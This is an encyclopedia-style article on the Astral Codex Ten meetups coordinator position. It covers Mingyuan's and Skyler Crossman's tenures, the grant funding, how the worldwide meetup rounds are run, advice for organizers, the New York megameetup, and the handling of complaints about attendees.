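# The Astral Codex Ten meetups coordinator: the job, its holders and its funding

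## What the position is, who has held it and who pays for it

Astral Codex Ten (ACX) is a blog about medicine, politics, philosophy and artificial intelligence by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist. He started it in January 2021 as the successor to Slate Star Codex (SSC), which he had written since 2013. *Meet the Meetups Czar*, an August 2026 post on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, put ACX's subscribers at about 125,000. Some readers meet in person, in parks, cafes and living rooms around the world. Many of their groups overlap with the rationalist community, the people and local groups that grew up around the forum LessWrong and related blogs. LessWrong hosts event pages for the meetups and a map of them.

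The meetups coordinator runs Alexander's worldwide meetup announcements and supports the volunteers who host. The blog usually calls the job "Meetups Czar", from the American nickname for an official in charge of a single problem. Mingyuan held the position until January 2023 and Skyler Crossman has held it since. Grantmakers have paid for some of the work at a rate of about $130,000 a year, but the known grants cover less than half of Skyler's time in the job.

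### What the coordinator does

In Astral Codex Ten's call for organizers, *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026), Alexander wrote that lots of readers are vaguely interested in meetups but don't try one until he makes a big deal about it. Some of those who try one become regulars. So each spring and fall he publishes a list with one meetup per city, called a Meetups Everywhere round. He makes the announcement, a local organizer in each city picks a time and place and shows up with a sign, and the coordinator does the work in between.

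Skyler described that work in a comment under the spring 2026 list on Astral Codex Ten. He does the spreadsheets and formatting behind the lists, keeps the accounts for reimbursing groups that need it, offers advice to organizers who are new or trying something more ambitious, and handles complaints that have to go above the local organizer. The spreadsheet work is tied to the two rounds, but complaints can arrive at any time of year, and the people on both sides have to trust whoever hears them.

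Local volunteers run the groups, not the coordinator. Alexander tells his readers that anyone who can fill in a form and turn up is qualified to organize. If several people in one city volunteer, he or Skyler picks one for the blog's listing, but anyone else can still hold a meetup.

The coordinator also doesn't always know what the groups are doing. In spring 2026 readers noticed that San Francisco was missing from the list. Skyler answered that nobody had volunteered and that the city's monthly meetups seemed to have petered out. A reader objected that they were lively and hadn't missed a month in years, and Skyler conceded that the group had moved off the mailing list he was watching. In the same thread he explained that the rounds are the only time of year when he gets almost everyone to fill out the same form. Between rounds he relies on what organizers choose to tell him.

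### From Mingyuan to Skyler

Mingyuan was a local organizer in the first round, which ran in April and May 2017. Alexander's list, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere* (2017), gives her as the contact for Chicago. Later that April, in SSC Chicago's *Call for organizers* (2017), she told her group that she was leaving the city for good within two months and that other people would have to start setting times and places. Somebody was already collecting results from organizers, since *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, an analysis of the first round, drew on information from 43 events. Collecting results is now part of the coordinator's job, but the analysis doesn't show that anyone held the position then.

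In August 2018, Alexander still seems to have handled the meetup list himself. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups 2018* (2018), he thanked the hosts in 85 cities and on one ship, named no coordinator, and asked people to mark comments containing corrections "@SCOTT" so that he could find them.

Mingyuan's first known title dates from 2019. In that year's call for meetups on Slate Star Codex, Alexander told organizers that "Mingyuan is Director Of Meetups", that she might have questions for them, and that he vouched for her. She also dealt with organizers in the comments under the post. One in Pune, India, had proposed 8 September, the day before Alexander expected to publish the list, and moved the meetup to 22 September after hearing from her.

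She therefore most likely started between August 2018 and the 2019 call, though the evidence isn't conclusive. She could have helped in 2018 without a title, and a post that names no coordinator is weak evidence that there wasn't one. But Alexander would have had little reason to vouch for her in 2019 if organizers had been dealing with her for years, so she more likely started shortly before that call than in 2017.

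The job's title changed over time. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019) describes Alexander's travels to meetups around the United States that fall. Mingyuan surveyed the organizers he had not been able to visit, and LessWrong's copy of the post refers to her as "the Official SSC Meetup Coordinator". By the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021), which covered 170 cities, she was "ACX Meetup Czar", and Alexander sent organizers with questions to her email address in place of the comment marked "@SCOTT".

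Travel also passed from Alexander to the coordinators, though more slowly. In 2021 Alexander still planned to attend about 15 of the 170 meetups, most of them in Europe. In April 2022 Mingyuan spent several weeks touring groups on the East Coast, and *Boston ACX meetup with special guest Mingyuan* (delton137, 2022) advertised her visit as an "inspection". By fall 2023 Alexander was telling readers that he had found the travelling tiring and would probably stick to his local meetup, while Skyler planned to visit cities including Berlin, Amsterdam, Cardiff and London.

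The posts that give Mingyuan these titles don't mention pay, so she may have been a volunteer throughout, or paid for some or all of her time. One large grant dates from the end of her time in the role, but it went to a project rather than a person.

Alexander announced the handover on 30 January 2023 in Open Thread 261, one of his regular posts for notices and open discussion. *Skyler*, an archive entry on one of the blog's recurring people, reproduces the text. Mingyuan was stepping down "after several years", and "Skyler from the Boston group" would replace her. Alexander gave no reason for the change. He also asked every organizer to fill in Skyler's Organizer Census, a count of the groups and Skyler's first public act as coordinator. Skyler's surname is Crossman, and he posts on LessWrong as Screwtape.

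The job grew almost at once. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 267*, Alexander called Skyler "Mingyuan's successor as Meetups Czar". He said that he held a big round of meetups every autumn, that people kept telling him to do it more often, and that he would add a smaller round that April. There has been a spring round every year since, so Skyler has had two rounds a year to organize instead of the one he inherited. In the same notice, Alexander announced an online conference for organizers, with Skyler as host.

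Skyler is still the coordinator in late 2026, unless the post changed hands in the autumn without an announcement. *Meetups Everywhere 2025*, the fall list posted on LessWrong, names Screwtape and Alexander (2025) as its authors. Alexander thanked "Meetups Czar Skyler" again in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), which covered more than 180 cities. The Slime Mold Time Mold interview with Skyler followed that August.

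### The grants

The known funding comes from three grantmakers with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and the donor Jaan Tallinn pays for most of the grants it recommends. The other two, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), are part of EA Funds. The LTFF mainly funds work to reduce risks from advanced AI and other global catastrophes, while the EAIF mainly funds community building and similar support work.

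| Date | Funder | Amount | Use | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | SFF | $140,000 | General support of "Rationality Meetups", through the Center for Applied Rationality | Funder's published list |
| October 2022 | LTFF | $130,000 | Twelve months' salary | Second-hand |
| Early 2023 | LTFF | $22,000 | ACX Everywhere meetups (pass-through money) | Funder's payout report |
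| Second quarter of 2025 | EAIF | $86,133 | Eight months' funding | Second-hand |

The two second-hand figures imply nearly the same monthly rate. The $86,133 for eight months comes to $10,767 a month, or about $129,200 a year, and the 2022 grant comes to $10,833 a month. If both paid for the same job, the rate barely changed in two and a half years, so it fell after adjusting for inflation.

A $130,000 grant is not necessarily equivalent to a $130,000 salary. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, explained his general approach to stipends in the fund's payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). He started from industry pay minus 30 percent, and thought self-employed people should get roughly 20 to 40 percent more than employees because they cover their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If the coordinator was self-employed, $130,000 would match an employee's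 salary of about $93,000 to $108,000. It is unclear whether the fund reasoned this way about the coordinator, or whom the October 2022 grant paid. The grant came three months before the public handover, which would fit a successor preparing to take over, but the date alone isn't enough to tell.

The SFF grant is harder to connect to a person. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists the recipient as "Rationality Meetups", and the money went through the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit known for its workshops on reasoning. The round came at the end of Mingyuan's last half-year as coordinator. Skyler's official email address has used the name Rationality Meetups since January 2023, so the project, or at least its name, continued after the handover. None of this shows whether the $140,000 went to Mingyuan, to Skyler, to events or to local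 groups' expenses.

The SFF's entry lists $140,000 twice, but the total is $140,000, not $280,000. The second figure is a Speculation Grant, which the SFF makes before a round is finished and then deducts from the final recommendation, and here the two were equal. The SFF gave no reasons for individual grants in that list. Six recommenders put numbers on the value of giving more to each applicant, Tallinn, as the funder, put numbers on how far to defer to each recommender, and the two sets of numbers together determined the amounts. The SFF also warns that its process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so a grant of this size may reflect strong support from only one of the six.

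Habryka did publish his reasons for the $22,000. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been among the largest donors to effective altruist causes, had collapsed in November 2022. Habryka wrote that he had since become more interested in diversifying the communities working on things he thought important to the future. SSC and ACX meetups seemed to him among the best candidates for new communities that would thrive, and their norms overlapped with those of the existing communities but still differed substantially.

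Habryka also had doubts. Many of these meetups don't try to do as much good as possible or to affect humanity's long-term future, and he thought that pushing them to do so would probably cause harm. Organizers would be taking money from effective altruist institutions that wanted them to produce talent, while the members had come to learn interesting things and meet people like themselves. That would give organizers a motive to deceive and could keep healthy local groups from forming. He said he had not resolved this concern. The grant was relatively small, he had talked it over with Skyler, and he decided to go ahead.

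The $22,000 that organizers spend on food and nametags is small enough not to be much of a worry. The salary is more of a concern, because the LTFF's grant for it was about six times the size of the one Habryka called small. The coordinator also helps choose organizers, advises them and hears complaints about them, so a funder who influenced the groups would probably do so most through his position. There is no evidence that any funder has tried to steer the meetups, and Alexander's own instructions work against it, since he tells activist groups that they are good in themselves but not really what his listings are for.

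The later move from the LTFF to the EAIF is consistent with an undated post in which the EAIF said it planned to evaluate all grants for local groups from then on, including rationality groups. The EAIF had more experience of judging community building, whatever a group's focus. The coordinator's grant was ordinary for the fund. When one of its managers, Besceli (2025), summed up the year, the EAIF had made 34 grants worth $2.4 million, an average of about $70,600 each. He also wrote that the fund needed to raise another $1.9 million to maintain that level of grantmaking in 2026.

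The two salary-sized grants pay for twenty months in total, but by early December 2026 Skyler had been coordinator for about forty-six. If the twelve-month LTFF grant began in October 2022, it ended by the fall of 2023, and the EAIF money arrived at least a year and a half later. It is not known what paid for the job in between. The SFF grant could have covered part of that gap, but even if all of it went to salary at the 2022 rate, it would have lasted about thirteen months, to the end of 2024 at the latest. Savings, other donors, later SFF rounds and unpaid work are all possible.

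Eight months of funding from the second quarter of 2025 would have run out between late 2025 and early 2026, depending on the start date. The source of the coordinator's funding since then is also unknown, but the job continued, since Skyler ran the spring 2026 round.

The pass-through money is separate and less well documented. In 2019 Alexander told organizers who had a great location but needed money to email him. From the fall of 2023 his calls for organizers said that Skyler could reimburse them for nametags, food and drinks. The spring 2026 call repeated the offer but added a warning that reimbursements were "likely going to go out slower than last year". Alexander gave no reason, and he didn't say that the amounts would be smaller or that organizers should claim less.

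## Running a worldwide round of meetups

For the spring 2026 round, volunteers had until 26 March to fill in a form. Alexander planned to publish the list of meetups around 27 March, and organizers could pick any day from 1 April to 31 May. The plan has been much the same for years. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Fall 2024* (2024) gave organizers until 22 August, with the list due the next day and meetups in September and October. In *Fall Meetups Everywhere*, the blog's call for the 2025 round, the organizers' deadline and the list date were each one day later.

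In spring 2026, turning a few hundred form entries into a public list took five days rather than one. Skyler said in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that the list went out on 31 March. He had told Alexander that he would want to add some nonsense to it if it slipped to 1 April, and about twenty minutes later he got an email saying that the post was live.

The delay mattered most for the earliest meetups. Alexander had advised organizers to leave at least a week after the list came out, and a first-time organizer in Beijing chose 3 April, a week after the planned publication date. The organizer did not know whether the city had any ACX readers, and asked people to text "before April 1st ideally". The list came out on 31 March, which left readers about a day to reply.

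### Recruiting organizers

Organizers use the form to give a place, a date and time, and a contact email address, and to answer a few short questions about how keen they are to host. Alexander deliberately requires little of them. In the spring call on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that many cities might not have an excited or qualified volunteer, and that he would rather have an unexcited, unqualified one than nobody.

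*Volunteer to host a meetup!*, an earlier LessWrong appeal by the person then doing the administrative work, also told readers that almost no one is "qualified" to host and that the meetups go fine anyway.

Some people hold back because they think a better host might come forward. Alexander tells them they can't take the job from someone more deserving, since he will choose if several people volunteer. He also warns about the bystander effect, in which people in a group leave a task to each other. The call for volunteers links to a public spreadsheet of cities that already have one, so readers can see whether theirs is missing. The spreadsheet is updated by hand, so a city may be missing only because its volunteer signed up recently.

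Established groups can also be left off the list if nobody fills in the form. When San Francisco was missing from the spring list, one reader guessed that the usual hosts had forgotten to do so. Alexander asks leaders of existing groups to sign up too, so that he knows they are still active. They can choose one of their regular meetings for him to advertise.

Volunteers also worry about getting stuck with the job. Alexander says that hosting once doesn't commit anyone to running a group forever, but that somebody should probably do it, and he asks one-time hosts to look for a successor at the meetup. He reasons that people defer to whoever organized the first event, so somebody who would never ask to take over might still say yes if the host asks for a volunteer.

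### Choosing which meetups to list

When several people volunteer for a city's one listing, Alexander chooses between them partly by their answers on the form. He gives priority to people who want to start a lasting group, and jokes that he tries not to pick people who hate ACX. The priority for lasting groups is slightly at odds with the promise that nobody has to continue, but it only matters in cities with more than one volunteer.

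Groups attached to LessWrong or effective altruism can apply, but Alexander asks them to consider carefully whether they want to be affiliated with ACX. Even if they do, he may prefer an ACX meetup in the same city. Mainly social groups suit his purpose better than groups that mainly do practical work for a cause.

In practice, ACX meetups can overlap with other groups' events or have a set topic. In the spring 2026 list on Astral Codex Ten, the Hobart organizer planned to combine the meetup with the local effective altruism group, which had grown out of an ACX meetup. Copenhagen's meetup had AI risk as its theme, though everyone was welcome and could talk about anything. The Freiburg meetup belonged to a rationality group, and its event page, *Freiburg im Breisgau, Germany* (2026), pointed to optional preparatory reading.

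Meetups in nearby cities are another problem, because they can split the audience for one good meetup into two small ones. In 2023 Skyler spent some of his programming time on an automatic check of the distances between meetups.

Nearby cities can have separate listings. When readers pointed out that the spring 2026 list included Berkeley but not San Francisco, a short train ride away, Skyler offered to add San Francisco. Both cities had enough readers for their own meetup. The list also had two Nigerian meetups on the same Saturday, in Jos and Mangu, whose map coordinates are about 35 miles apart. Merging two meetups is easier to justify when neither organizer can count on a crowd, but some people would then have to travel farther.

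### From the form to the event pages

Skyler described the data work in detail in the fall of 2023. At that time a round went through these steps:

1. Skyler collects the meetups in a spreadsheet. Most come from the form, but some organizers email him or reach him in other ways.
2. He exports the spreadsheet as a CSV file, a plain-text table, and runs two short programs on it. One produces the text for the blog. The other produces a JSON file, which holds the same entries in a format that other software can read.
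3. He pastes the text into a draft for Alexander, and one of them adds the introduction and says which meetups they will attend. Skyler fixes the bold type and headings by hand, because he can't set them automatically in the blog's editor.
4. He puts the JSON file into an import for LessWrong's software. A member of the LessWrong team checks it, makes some changes and tests it against the site's database.
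5. Alexander publishes the post, and LessWrong runs the import for real. It creates a page for any meetup that doesn't have one and gives control of the page to the account with the organizer's email address.

The spring 2026 list still fits this description. Alexander thanked the LessWrong team and told organizers they could claim the pages the team had made for them by logging in with the email address from the form or messaging the team. The Freiburg page dates from 2 April, two days after the blog post.

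Skyler keeps using the spreadsheet after the list is out, for reminder emails and follow-up surveys. He likes to survey organizers within a week of their meetup, so he needs, for example, the email addresses of everyone hosting between 14 and 20 September. These are much easier to get from a spreadsheet than from a long blog post.

### Errors and late changes

The day before publication, the spreadsheet is the only authoritative record of the meetups. After publication, the details also appear in the blog post and on the LessWrong pages. Organizers can edit only their LessWrong pages, and Skyler isn't notified when they do. If an organizer changes a meetup's date there, the blog post may still show the old date and Skyler's reminder may go out for the wrong day. He tries to keep at least the spreadsheet and the blog post consistent.

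A fourth version of the list goes out by email to the blog's subscribers, and nobody can correct it after that. In spring 2026 one organizer realized too late that the list would show their email address. Skyler answered that he could get the post edited but couldn't change the email already sent.

For the Bangkok meetup, the organizer's wife wrote in the comments that the venue had temporarily closed and asked Alexander to change the location to a cafe called Sarnies Sukhumvit 39. Skyler replied and made the change, but the map link still led to the old venue, with a note beside it saying new coordinates were coming.

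Other changes came in during the same few days. Mumbai's organizer moved the meetup from 5 to 12 April, and Trento's moved from 29 April to 3 May. The Moscow organizer had entered 4 May instead of 4 April and noticed only the day before the meetup. He offered to hold another a month later if enough people had missed it. A Columbus organizer had filled in the form too late for the list, so Skyler added the meetup afterwards, when many subscribers had probably read the email and might not look again. One reader turned up for a meetup that wasn't happening, because the organizer had entered the date only as a placeholder.

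The LessWrong pages have mistakes too, but smaller ones. *Dallas* (Ethan, 2025) advertised a fall meetup but called it the spring one. *San Francisco* (2026) advertised a spring meetup but called it the fall one. Reused text from an earlier round would explain both mistakes, and neither would have sent anyone to the wrong place.

Many groups also announce their meetups on their own chat servers, so readers have one more place to check and can be unsure which announcement to trust. This happened even in Boston, which is Skyler's own group and lists his address as a contact on the event page. On *Boston, USA—ACX Spring Schelling 2026* (2026), a reader asked whether the meetup was still on because they couldn't find it on the group's Discord server. (A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without having to agree on it first.) The meetup was still on, and the server listed it under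 upcoming events.

In Mingyuan's time, the 2021 list on Astral Codex Ten included a rule that readers should trust the spreadsheet if it differed from the post. The instructions at the top of the spring 2026 list have no such rule. They tell organizers to email Skyler with changes and warn that he will be slower than usual to respond.

### The 2023 proposal to export the listings

In the fall of 2023, a LessWrong user suggested exporting the meetup listings from LessWrong so that the different lists would stop diverging. It was too late to do this for that round, but there was plenty of time before the next one.

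Skyler agreed that this was a problem and said he would be highly motivated to keep all three versions in perfect sync if he knew how. One obstacle was that LessWrong also lists events that don't belong in a round, such as a book swap the Boston group was holding that night. The user suggested either flagging the right events or requiring "ACX Everywhere" in their titles. Skyler replied that the automatically created pages already had those words in their titles, but those made by organizers did not. He thought a flag should not be hard to add, but until then he would have to filter out the other events every time he pulled the listings.

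He also thought an automatic link between the spreadsheet and LessWrong was "definitely doable", but he hadn't had time to build it. He had spent his programming hours that year on the distance check and on adapting to LessWrong's new database. He had also just made a series of copying errors in a process with too many manual steps.

The blog post would have been harder to include. Some organizers who sign up late don't have or want LessWrong accounts, so a list exported from LessWrong would miss them unless someone made their pages for them. Someone would also still have to update the post. Skyler was still editing it by hand in spring 2026, so if he ever built the link, it didn't cover the blog.

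An export would also have prevented few of the errors readers reported that spring. The wrong Moscow date, the placeholder, the late Columbus entry and the missing San Francisco group all started with organizers, and software would have copied the wrong date too. An export would have helped more with changes like Bangkok's, where the organizer had the right information and it had to reach every version of the list. But the comments probably understate that kind of error, since most readers see only one version and wouldn't notice that another differs.

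An easier improvement would be to email every organizer just before publication and ask them to confirm their entry. This could have caught the Moscow date and the placeholder, but it would take longer than the one day the schedule allows between the deadline and publication.

### Was there a fall 2026 round?

There are usually two rounds a year, but it is unclear whether the fall round took place in 2026. No call for organizers or list of meetups has been found for it. In the two previous years the form had closed by 23 August. On 24 August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 448*, Alexander was recruiting organizers for a different project and didn't mention an ordinary ACX round. That is only weak evidence that there was no fall round, because he normally puts the call in a separate post.

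The other project was a round of effective altruism meetups at colleges, sponsored by an organization called Nest. In *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, posted on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked existing college groups to register a meetup that he could advertise, and asked ACX readers at colleges without a group to host one. ACX and Nest offered to advertise the meetups for free and cover their costs. As in an ordinary round, hosts could hold a single social event or turn it into something bigger.

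This round followed the usual method of a call, a form and then a list, but the selection worked differently. It mainly targeted effective altruism groups, which might lose out to an ACX meetup in an ordinary round. The recruiters also sought organizers in particular places, whereas in an ordinary round Alexander mostly takes whichever cities volunteer. Alexander's open thread named 19 colleges that still had no organizer and that someone called Matt considered the highest priority, including MIT, Harvard and Duke.

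The list was out by 3 September. Some organizers had filled in the form before booking a room, so Astral Codex Ten advised readers to check any unconfirmed location a day or two before the meetup.

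## Helping organizers between rounds

A round gives a city one well-advertised meetup. Whether a second one follows depends mostly on the organizer, a volunteer who may never have met another organizer. Both coordinators have tried to help with written advice and personal contact, and Skyler also runs a large event. Written advice takes the least work, since one post can serve every group. Complaints about attendees can take far more time, and Skyler says they were most of the reason Mingyuan gave up the job.

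### Written advice

Mingyuan started a sequence of advice posts on LessWrong in October 2021, with an introduction and a long post on choosing a venue. Both appear on the site's topic page *Meetups & Local Communities*, along with *Soft skills for meetups*, which she adapted in September 2022 from a memo for an organizers' retreat. Her most important advice there was that organizers who don't know how to do something should admit it and work around it. For instance, someone who is bad at small talk could ask a sociable regular to look after new arrivals.

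Skyler was writing meetup guides before he became coordinator. His *Running a Basic Meetup* dates from August 2022. In March 2023 he began *Meetup Tips*, a sequence of small tricks that are easy to copy once somebody has thought of them. For example, he had no nametags at the first meetup he ran, but he brought them to his next one after seeing a roll of blank stickers and a marker pen at someone else's.

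*Meetup Tip: The Greeter* (2023) recommends that one person say hello to arrivals and talk with them for a minute or two. Otherwise, first-timers may mill around, unsure how to introduce themselves to people who are already talking. Ideally, the greeter also remembers names and steers newcomers into a conversation.

*Meetup Tip: Heartbeat Messages* (2023) takes its name from computing, where a heartbeat is a signal that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Similarly, an email to a meetup group, even one with no news, shows that the group still has an active organizer and reminds people that they had meant to come. Skyler wouldn't send these messages more than twice as often as the group meets, and he doubts that a group that meets weekly needs them at all.

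Heartbeats only reach people on the right channel, which is how Skyler lost track of San Francisco's group.

The latest tip on the topic page, *The Second Organizer*, came out in November 2025. A group with only one organizer can end when that person gets tired of it or moves away, as Mingyuan did from Chicago.

Skyler's guide to a basic ACX Everywhere meetup is for people who have just volunteered. He suggests a park or a food court, because nobody can predict the turnout and people at restaurant tables tend to talk only to their neighbours. The most common complaint he hears is probably that people couldn't find the meetup, so he recommends that organizers bring a large sign or wear a silly hat. He also suggests a signup sheet, preferably an online form opened by QR code, since handwritten email addresses can be hard to read.

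He advises organizers to copy a sentence telling people to come even if they feel awkward or aren't typical ACX readers. Many attendees have said they came only because of that sentence. They may be wrong about that, but it is easy to add.

*Meetup in a box* is a sequence of activities for groups that have run out of things to do. It is meant to work like a board game, where you open the box and follow the instructions. Skyler thinks organizers sometimes rely too much on heroic effort, and the activities save them from inventing their own. Labels show what group size each activity suits and whether a group can repeat it. An "Investment" label marks activities that need a lot of trust and are a bad choice with many newcomers. Organizers who can't decide are told to run Outrangeous, a game that works for any number of people and needs only a phone or computer.

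LessWrong's page *Meetups (specific examples)* includes many of Skyler's activities, such as Lightning Talks, Taboo Wall and Steelmanning the Devil. It also includes "Meetup In a Box: Year In Review", an activity by Czynski.

Organized activities are mostly for later meetups. In Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022), Alexander warned hosts that people at a first meetup will probably just want to talk, and that an organized "fun" event would probably annoy them.

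### Visits, retreats and online help

Mingyuan's East Coast tour in spring 2022 let her see how groups ran and share what she had learned elsewhere. In Boston, delton137 announced that she would meet the group at Harvard's Science Center, share her lessons on running good meetups, and then visit the university's art museums with them. In the same notice, delton137 called her the founder of Rationality Meetups, so she had started the project before the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant later that year.

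Skyler has travelled more widely, but he can visit only a few groups. Alexander's notices, collected in the archive entry *Skyler*, list provisional plans to visit five cities in spring 2023 and nine that fall, then seven and six in the two rounds of 2024. The spring rounds had more than eighty cities each, so he planned to visit fewer than one in ten in those rounds. Boston and Berkeley were on every list, and in 2024 he planned no visits outside North America. Visits are least likely to reach organizers in cities with no other groups nearby, who probably need them most.

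Retreats bring organizers together. After the global retreat in 2022, Sam F. Brown announced a 2023 retreat for Europe, the Middle East and Africa that September, and an announcement for the Asia-Pacific region followed in October. Regional retreats require less travel, and the people who meet there are more likely to see each other again. It is unclear how many organizers attended either one.

Skyler planned online conferences, which require no travel, for 1 April 2023 and 23 March 2024, both shortly before the spring meetups. Alexander especially encouraged people planning their first meetup to apply, so that they could talk to experienced organizers before hosting. There is no known conference after 2024.

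Organizers also have a Discord server, where they can ask each other questions without waiting for the coordinator. For Ballots Everywhere, a separate set of meetups in 2024, Alexander sent organizers who had a problem with their session to a channel on the server, where they might find someone else to lead it. Organizers who aren't on the server can email Skyler to join.

### The New York megameetup

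Skyler also runs the East Coast Rationalist Megameetup, a weekend gathering in New York each December. It takes place alongside the city's Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony of songs and speeches. In *On the Rationalist Megameetup* (2024), he traces the gathering to 2011, when groups in nearby cities carpooled to New York and slept on local members' couches. Later organizers held it in a group house, then a mall, then rented apartments. Skyler took over in 2019 and moved it to a hotel in 2023, after attendees complained of crowding and said they would pay more for space.

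Skyler (2024) wrote in *Registrations Open for 2024 NYC Secular Solstice* that the event had reached capacity in every space since 2019. The 2024 venue had a conference space big enough to hold the Solstice as well. There was also a block of discounted hotel rooms and combined registration for the two events.

Attendance at the megameetup is in the low hundreds at most, going by Skyler's remarks. In 2024 he wrote of people driving three hours to meet a hundred others, and in 2025 he wrote that over a hundred people applaud each year when someone thanks him at the event. There is no exact count or public budget for either year. He also said that in 2023, tickets with lodging for both the megameetup and a similar weekend in Germany would together have cost less than a ticket without lodging for LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley run by the LessWrong team.

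A venue for the event is hard to find because it has to meet four requirements. It has to be in New York, within reach of the Solstice by subway. It has to have sleeping space, because every year someone discovers at about three in the morning that they have no bed. It has to be large enough for everyone at the Solstice to attend the afterparty, and it has to offer an option about as cheap as a hostel. Skyler summarized the problem as "Overnight, large, NYC, or cheap, pick three." He expected to give up cheapness first and sleeping space second, and hoped that charging some people more would keep places affordable for students and newcomers.

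His own experience supports keeping both. He came to his first Solstice with little money, stayed in a hostel far from everything and made no friends. The next time, the megameetup had overnight space for less than the hostel charged, and he made lots of friends. That is only one person's experience, but the event exists largely to give others similar ones. He wants people to make friends and learn some rationality, and some newcomers later run meetups, as he did.

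He has handled the growing workload partly by shifting tasks to attendees. In 2023, attendees paid him for a share of a room and he matched them with roommates. In 2024, they found roommates on Discord, and one person rented the room and was paid back by the others. This requires attendees to trust each other more but gives them more choice.

He considered limiting numbers by application, or splitting the event among several apartments, where people would mix less. A reader suggested raising prices as places ran out, but admitted this would make budgeting harder. Skyler would rather the event grew, and thinks it could plausibly become like a big fan convention, with tens of thousands of people.

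The 2025 event was the first under Skyler to have an opening speech. He described the speech the same weekend in *Irresponsible and Unreasonable Takes on Meetups Organizing*, which he posted as Screwtape. He wanted people to make friends and learn rationality, so he told them to introduce themselves to a stranger three times, with a different question each time. He had just told them the answer to the last question, the formula for Bayes' theorem, which is the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

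### The December 2025 exchange

That post was a reply to another organizer, jenn. In *Opinionated Takes on Meetups Organizing*, published on 20 December 2025, she wrote that Skyler's advice was great and that his position obliged him to give reasonable and responsible advice. She then offered advice that people could reasonably object to, based on about a hundred meetups and two weekend retreats in two years.

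Her first rule was that organizers should not do anything they find annoying, including things Skyler recommends, such as providing food or meeting on a regular schedule. She thinks burnout is the most important failure to avoid. She would rather a city had mildly bad meetups indefinitely than ideal ones for a while and then none.

Skyler answered a little over two days later, at one in the morning. He had just finished running the megameetup and had slept about twelve hours in the last seventy-two. He said all this at the top of the post and warned that he was more likely to regret it than almost anything else he had published under his name. The post shouldn't count as official policy, but the habits it describes are older than that weekend.

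He agreed with her on the first rule. The Boston group meets on Wednesdays because that day suits him, in a bar he can easily get to. He has run two meetups that nobody attended, and he planned to repeat one of them, a reading of a rationalist version of *Hamlet*. He also told organizers to ask others to pay, including "meetup czars funded by grants and working too many second jobs". If he meant himself, grants were only part of his income by the end of 2025.

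Jenn and Skyler differ more on the organizer's role. Jenn wants a "benevolent dictator" who shapes the group, because otherwise an attendee will, and probably do it worse. She asks people who dominate a conversation to talk 50 or 80 percent less, and invites quieter people to join in. Skyler also tells attendees what to do, but he starts from what he enjoys, which is practising rationality, testing his own games and meeting new people.

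The clearest case is readings, which jenn wants organizers to assign often, without excusing regulars who skip them. She argues that slowing the discussion down for the unprepared gives the people who did the reading less reason to do it next time. Skyler doesn't much enjoy reading groups on the Sequences, LessWrong's founding essays, and doesn't run them when he is organizing for himself. A commenter on jenn's post had compromised by setting aside the first hour of the meetup for reading, but had also been pleasantly surprised by how well assigned readings worked at another group.

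Jenn's approach may suit an established rationality group better than a typical ACX one. Alexander's rounds are for readers who are vaguely interested and might come once, and compulsory homework would probably put many of them off, though Jenn excuses newcomers from it the first time. She also limits her most contentious topics to people who have already come to several meetups. Skyler said he would do culture-war meetups only for a lot of money.

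They also handled lodging differently. Jenn hated arranging it for her weekend events and has stopped, so attendees now find their own. Skyler had treated a place to sleep as one of the megameetup's basic requirements a year earlier, and he spent the 2025 weekend worrying that his guests might burn down a hostel. Providing lodging makes it easier for a student with no money to come, but an organizer who doesn't have to arrange it is more likely to be willing to run the event again.

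Neither had measured results, so the disagreement is mostly about taste and experience. One commenter told Skyler that his takes were still quite responsible and suggested more unreasonable ones, such as holding one very left-wing and one very right-wing meetup a year.

### Complaints about attendees

Skyler later wrote that, according to Mingyuan, more than half of her reason for stepping down was getting entangled in community conflicts. About a month after he took over, she gave him a draft essay on why the problem was impossible. By then, he already had a new case in his inbox. Mingyuan published the essay in January 2024 as *The impossible problem of due process*. Skyler has said that if he ever resigns, conflict will be among the three most likely reasons.

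Skyler doesn't think the problem is impossible, but he agrees with much of her case against panels, the small committees that communities sometimes set up to investigate complaints. An investigation can take hundreds of hours, often with no reasonable way to establish the truth. If the panel clears someone who is a danger, that person can cite the ruling for years. He has also seen people quote mixed rulings out of context in their own favour.

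Panels can also have trouble enforcing their decisions. The rationalist community has no membership list or single point of entry, so a panel that forms in the middle of a dispute may have nothing to ban anyone from. Skyler thinks a panel can work if a website, chat server or venue that can exclude people agrees in advance to carry out the panel's decisions.

The coordinator's authority has similar limits. Skyler runs the megameetup and has a say in which organizers the blog lists, but he doesn't moderate LessWrong or the blog's comments. When someone online referred to an "ACX Meetup Board", he replied that he knew of no board of directors for the meetups. The person had meant a community panel. He can advise independent groups, but the local organizer usually has to decide who may come. Dropping a group from the list would be a stronger step, but it would also affect everyone else in the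 city and wouldn't stop the group from meeting.

Neither coordinator seems to have published a fixed procedure for complaints. Skyler has given organizers some general advice, much of it gathered from other communities. Skyler advises them to separate what they saw, what they heard from others and how they interpret it, and to talk to any attendee they are asked to act against. Anyone who agrees to hear complaints should also say what the job covers, or it can grow beyond what one person can handle.

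Skyler thinks conflict is harder than the rest of organizing because some of the people offering advice have a reason to give bad advice. Few people would want to sabotage the choice of venue, but someone who expects complaints against them has an interest in how the group handles complaints. He estimates that about half of the people who have pressed very strong views on him turned out to have complaints against them, and that the rules they favoured would have cleared them.

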